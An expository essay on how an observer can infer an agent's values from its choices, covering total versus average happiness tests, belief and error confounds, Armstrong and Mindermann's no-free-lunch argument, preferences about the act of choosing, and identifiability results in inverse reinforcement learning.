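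Two more questions would make the test more useful. The certain option stays the same in all three.

| Coin toss | Expected total | Expected average | The condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at 50 or 15,000 at 10 | 200,000 | 30 | The toss |
| 5,000 at 15 or 15,000 at 25 | 225,000 | 20 | The toss |
| 5,000 at 8 or 15,000 at 24 | 200,000 | 16 | The certain option |

The second question tests the total with the expected average fixed. The third identifies people who simply like gambling, since they would pass the first two. The experimenter should show the total and the average for every outcome, so that neither is easier to see than the other. Someone who gives all three required answers might still fail at other levels, but one clear wrong answer refutes the condition for that person.

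To find out why somebody fails, we would also need the even-chance test for interaction. When we apply it to total and average, we can't keep the expected number of people equal. For example, an even chance of 10,000 people at 30 or 10,000 at 60 has the same possible totals and averages as an even chance of 5,000 at 60 or 20,000 at 30, but the first gamble has an expected 10,000 people and the second 12,500. A preference between them could therefore come from a different neutral level or a dislike of large populations, rather than from an interaction between total and average.

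The test is simpler for your own and your family's happiness, and it doesn't need numbers. One coin toss either makes both you and the rest of your family much happier for four years or leaves everyone as they are. The other makes either only you or only the rest of your family much happier. The expected levels are the same, so someone who meets the condition is indifferent. Anyone who insists on one toss even when the other comes with a small payment fails the test. But many people can't imagine being much happier while their family is not, and may refuse to accept the premise.

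## What an observer must know about the agent

Participants who reject the premise of a question may answer a different question without saying so. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* reports seven studies in which 968 people judged moral dilemmas. Even when told exactly what an action would lead to, participants substituted their own estimates of what was likely to happen, and these estimates influenced their judgments.

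The certainty and expectation conditions concern only the agent's values. To apply them, an observer also has to know what the agent believes, how well it chooses, and whether it cares about being the one who chooses.

### What the agent thinks it is choosing

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path, which will kill that person.

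Suppose a participant wants as few deaths as possible, but thinks a push has only a 10% chance of stopping the trolley. By that estimate, pushing leads to 5.5 expected deaths (1 + 90% of 5), and doing nothing leads to 5. The participant uses the switch but refuses to push. An observer who assumes the participant believes the description will conclude that they care about something besides the number of deaths.

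In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) ran two experiments with dilemmas similar to these. Participants' estimates of the outcome probabilities differed between the dilemmas and correlated with their choices. This doesn't prove that the estimates caused the choices, because people who find pushing abhorrent may persuade themselves that it wouldn't work.

The same problem affects choices between populations. Suppose a settlement will have 100 people at happiness level 10, and the agent turns down a policy that would raise everyone to 12. To an observer who thinks the population will stay at 100, the agent seems to prefer lower average happiness with the population fixed, which would violate the certainty condition. But the agent may expect families to have fewer children under the policy, so that only 80 people will ever live there. Total happiness would then be 960 instead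 of 1,000, and the agent turns the policy down because it wants more total happiness. Under either condition, an option holds a value fixed only if it does so by the agent's own estimates.

An agent may also wrongly believe that an option isn't available. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that somebody who prefers x can choose y for this reason. Hausman concludes that we can't infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs.

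### Different beliefs and values, same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. If she had folded, Bob would have won.

She may call because she wants the money. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, only one beats her, so on the cards alone she has a 99.9% chance of winning. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot. He has been playing very confidently, and if she judges his hand by his manner, she might put her chance of winning at only 20%, which would make calling the best way to lose. These two possible value functions are exact opposites, but each fits the call when combined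 with suitable beliefs.

We could learn more by watching Alice in a game where she can see Bob's cards. But watching more choices doesn't always help. The settlement in the earlier example has either 10 or 90 people, and each programme makes everyone there happier by x if it is small and by y if it is large. The table compares two agents who differ in both values and beliefs.

| The agent maximises | Chance it gives to the small settlement | What it expects a programme to add |
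|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 50% | 0.5·x + 0.5·y |
| Total happiness | 90% | 0.9 × 10·x + 0.1 × 90·y = 9·x + 9·y |

The total in the last row is always 18 times the average in the row above, so both agents rank all such programmes the same way. An observer could not tell the agents apart by offering them more of these choices.

Measuring the agents' beliefs first, by the usual method, does not distinguish these two agents. The observer offers each agent a choice between a prize it receives only if the settlement is small and the same prize with a known probability, and adjusts that probability until the agent is indifferent. Suppose the prize is 10 extra units of happiness for one inhabitant. The agent that maximises the total is indifferent at 90%, which matches its belief. But the prize adds 1 to the average in a settlement of 10 people and only 1/9 in a settlement of 90. For the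 agent that maximises the average, the prize is therefore worth 0.5 if it depends on the settlement being small, and about 0.56 if it is certain. This agent is also indifferent at 90%, although it believes the probability that the settlement is small is 50%.

The method works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent regardless of the settlement's size. We would already have to know what the agent values in order to choose such a prize. A better method is to decide the size by tossing a coin in front of the agent. If both agents believe the coin is fair, they will choose differently between the two programmes in the earlier example.

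### Telling values from errors

Even an observer who knows the agent's beliefs must decide which of its choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't do this from behaviour alone. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. They divide the agent into a reward function, which represents its values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer has to find the right planner and reward function from the policy they produce.

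Every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. Take the animal shelter that maximises 2·dogs + 3·cats. These descriptions all predict exactly what it does:

- It wants to rehome animals, with weights of 2 and 3, and always picks the best option.
- It wants to rehome as few animals as possible, with the same weights, and always picks the worst option by its own standards.
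- It wants nothing, and follows a fixed list of instructions.
- It wants only to obey that list, and does so perfectly.

The ambiguity could be harmful if someone built a machine to act on the shelter's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

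Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also give us a program for the policy, since we only need to run one on the other. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
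2. The descriptions with the list need only the policy and a few extra instructions. They are therefore among the simplest descriptions available.
3. To get from the ordinary shelter to the one that wants to rehome as few animals as possible, we only have to reverse the planner and the reward function. This takes very little code, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.
4. A description that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which habits are biases and how strong each bias is.

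Armstrong and Mindermann support the fourth step with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description of these people would have to include this effect as an error, along with its size. They offer the step as a conjecture, and it seems the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable description contains more information than the policy, but it need not be longer than the shortest program for the policy. The laws of planetary motion also apply to planets that don't exist, yet they may be the shortest way to produce a table of where the real planets have been. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain that person's values and biases as parts.

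This objection doesn't affect the third step. Even if the reasonable description were the simplest, a description with the opposite values would be almost as simple.

### What modest assumptions can restore

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

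For example, we could assume that an agent usually picks the better option by its own standards when the choice is easy. If the shelter nearly always rehomes two dogs when it could have rehomed one, we can then reject the description in which it wants to rehome as few dogs as possible.

A more exact assumption about errors lets an observer learn from them. Under Boltzmann rationality, a common model, the logarithm of the odds that an agent chooses one option over another is proportional to the difference in their utility, so the agent makes more mistakes when the options are close. Suppose the shelter picks one cat over one dog 73% of the time, and two dogs over one dog 88% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 2. The second dog is therefore worth twice the difference between a cat and a dog, so a cat has one and a half times the weight of a dog. If the shelter never made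 mistakes, it would choose the cat and the two dogs every time, and we would learn only which option it prefers in each pair. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, but stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

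If the form is wrong, the weights will be wrong. Suppose the shelter's manager chooses at random 40% of the time and otherwise chooses perfectly. The manager then picks the better option 80% of the time in both comparisons, and the same calculation gives a cat twice the weight of a dog.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. A manager may treat any probability below 10% as zero, and so choose to rehome 3 dogs for certain over a 5% chance of rehoming 100. The expected number of dogs rehomed is higher with the gamble, and the number of cats is certain and the same either way, so the shelter fails both the certainty condition and the expectation condition. It seems to be cautious about dogs. We could show the manager the calculation and offer the choice again. If the manager switches, we can reasonably treat the earlier choice as a mistake. But we would also be assuming that people's later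 judgments are better than their earlier ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices where many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them.

In practice, researchers often assume that people choose well, given their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices, and both fields start from this assumption. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This suggests that the assumption is good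 enough for choosing a route, which people practise often. It is weaker evidence that people choose well when gambling with the happiness of whole populations, because nobody has practice at that.

### Preferences about choosing

An agent can have correct beliefs, make no mistakes and still choose something other than what it would most like to receive. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, discuss an example by Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally.

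Suppose Norma is dividing $10 between herself and another person, and taking it all would make her feel guilt as bad as losing $8. An equal split is worth 5 to her, and taking everything is worth 10 − 8 = 2. If somebody else gave her everything without asking her, it would be worth 10, because she would feel no guilt.

We can't discover this by letting Norma choose whether to make the decision. Suppose she could hand it to someone who will certainly give her all the money. She would still be responsible, because she could have kept the decision and shared equally. Handing it over is worth 2 to her and sharing equally is worth 5, so she keeps the decision and splits the money. An observer would conclude that taking away the equal split would make her worse off, when it would actually take her from 5 to 10.

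Suppose Paula has the same feelings as Norma and also hates having others decide for her. To her, this is as bad as losing $9, whatever she receives. Being given everything is worth only 1 to her, so she really is better off when she can choose. But she makes the same choices as Norma. In general, an agent's choices stay the same if we add to its utility any number that depends only on which options it has, because that number is the same for every option on the menu.

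Economists often try to avoid this problem by studying choices between menus. If someone is indifferent between receiving $2 and doing a task that pays $3, economists infer that the task costs the person $1. This assumes that people have no feelings about choosing the menu itself. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding more stages, such as choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish, doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. Any values we assign to the outcomes will fit the data, given some set of feelings about the choices at each stage.

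Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with questions about feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. For instance, they could take $2 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. They also rated how strongly they expected each option to make them feel emotions such as guilt, pride and financial satisfaction. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight participants gave to each feeling. They then applied these weights to the feelings participants reported when a computer had chosen the division.

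Participants were better off with any division when the computer chose it without showing the alternative than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. An observer who looked only at choices would therefore overestimate how much people want to be given an equal division, and could even be wrong about which division they would rather receive.

The method assumes that people report their feelings accurately enough and that only their own mental states matter to them. A mother who would rather have her son well than merely believe he is well doesn't fit the second assumption.

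Norma's case also makes it hard to tell how an agent weighs its own happiness against other people's. When she gives up $5 for her friend, she seems to value the friend's happiness. However, an egoist with the same capacity for guilt would do the same. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to vary the friend's share while holding Norma's guilt fixed, but her guilt depends on what she chooses. The difference hardly matters for predicting Norma's own decisions, but it does matter when somebody else has to decide for her.

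### How far more choices narrow the possibilities

Suppose now that the agent's beliefs are correct, that we know how it makes mistakes, and that it doesn't care about the act of choosing itself. How much can we learn from unlimited data? Computer scientists study this question as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The reward function usually gives a number to each step, and the agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers, often with less weight on later ones.

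Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a customer. If we also give it 4 for entering a courtyard and take away 4 when it leaves, every route to the customer still earns 10 (ignoring any discount for later steps), and the robot's behaviour stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of expert behaviour removes this ambiguity.

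Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over complete courses of events determine an agent's rewards except for potential shaping, the scale of the rewards, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. This remaining ambiguity matters little here, because our values apply to complete courses of events, not to single steps. Watching an agent act optimally leaves much more undetermined.

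A more serious ambiguity arises when one action can lead to several outcomes. Suppose the shelter will pay up to €25 for a poster that is equally likely to attract a dog lover or a cat lover. Rehoming a dog could be worth €20 to the shelter and rehoming a cat €30, or a dog could be worth €50 and a cat nothing. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in this town. In a town where 90% of the people who respond are dog lovers, a poster would be worth €21 on the first description and €45 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment may be almost arbitrary wherever the probabilities change.

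But we can also find the answer by using the other town. If the shelter pays up to €21 there, the two prices together imply that a dog is worth €20 and a cat €30. The towns have to differ enough in their share of dog lovers. If 51% of people in the other town were dog lovers, an error of 10 cents in the price there would change our estimate for a dog by €5. With 90%, the same error would change it by about 13 cents.

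Some environments are also more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same kinds of cells in different layouts. A learner that sees only the second grid finds a reward function that works in both, whereas one that sees only the first is left with more possible reward functions and may fail in the second.

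*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches an expert. The learner first goes through all the available environments in turn, then picks whichever one it should learn most from. In experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward function. The paper's main guarantees assume an optimal expert whose degree of randomness the learner knows, and the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

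When population size is fixed and known, maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness lead to the same choices, so an observer needs to see choices involving other sizes to distinguish the two goals. However, an observer can't determine whether an agent is competent by watching it in more environments. A shelter that wants to rehome as few animals as possible but always picks the wrong option will behave, in every town, like a competent shelter that wants to rehome as many as possible.
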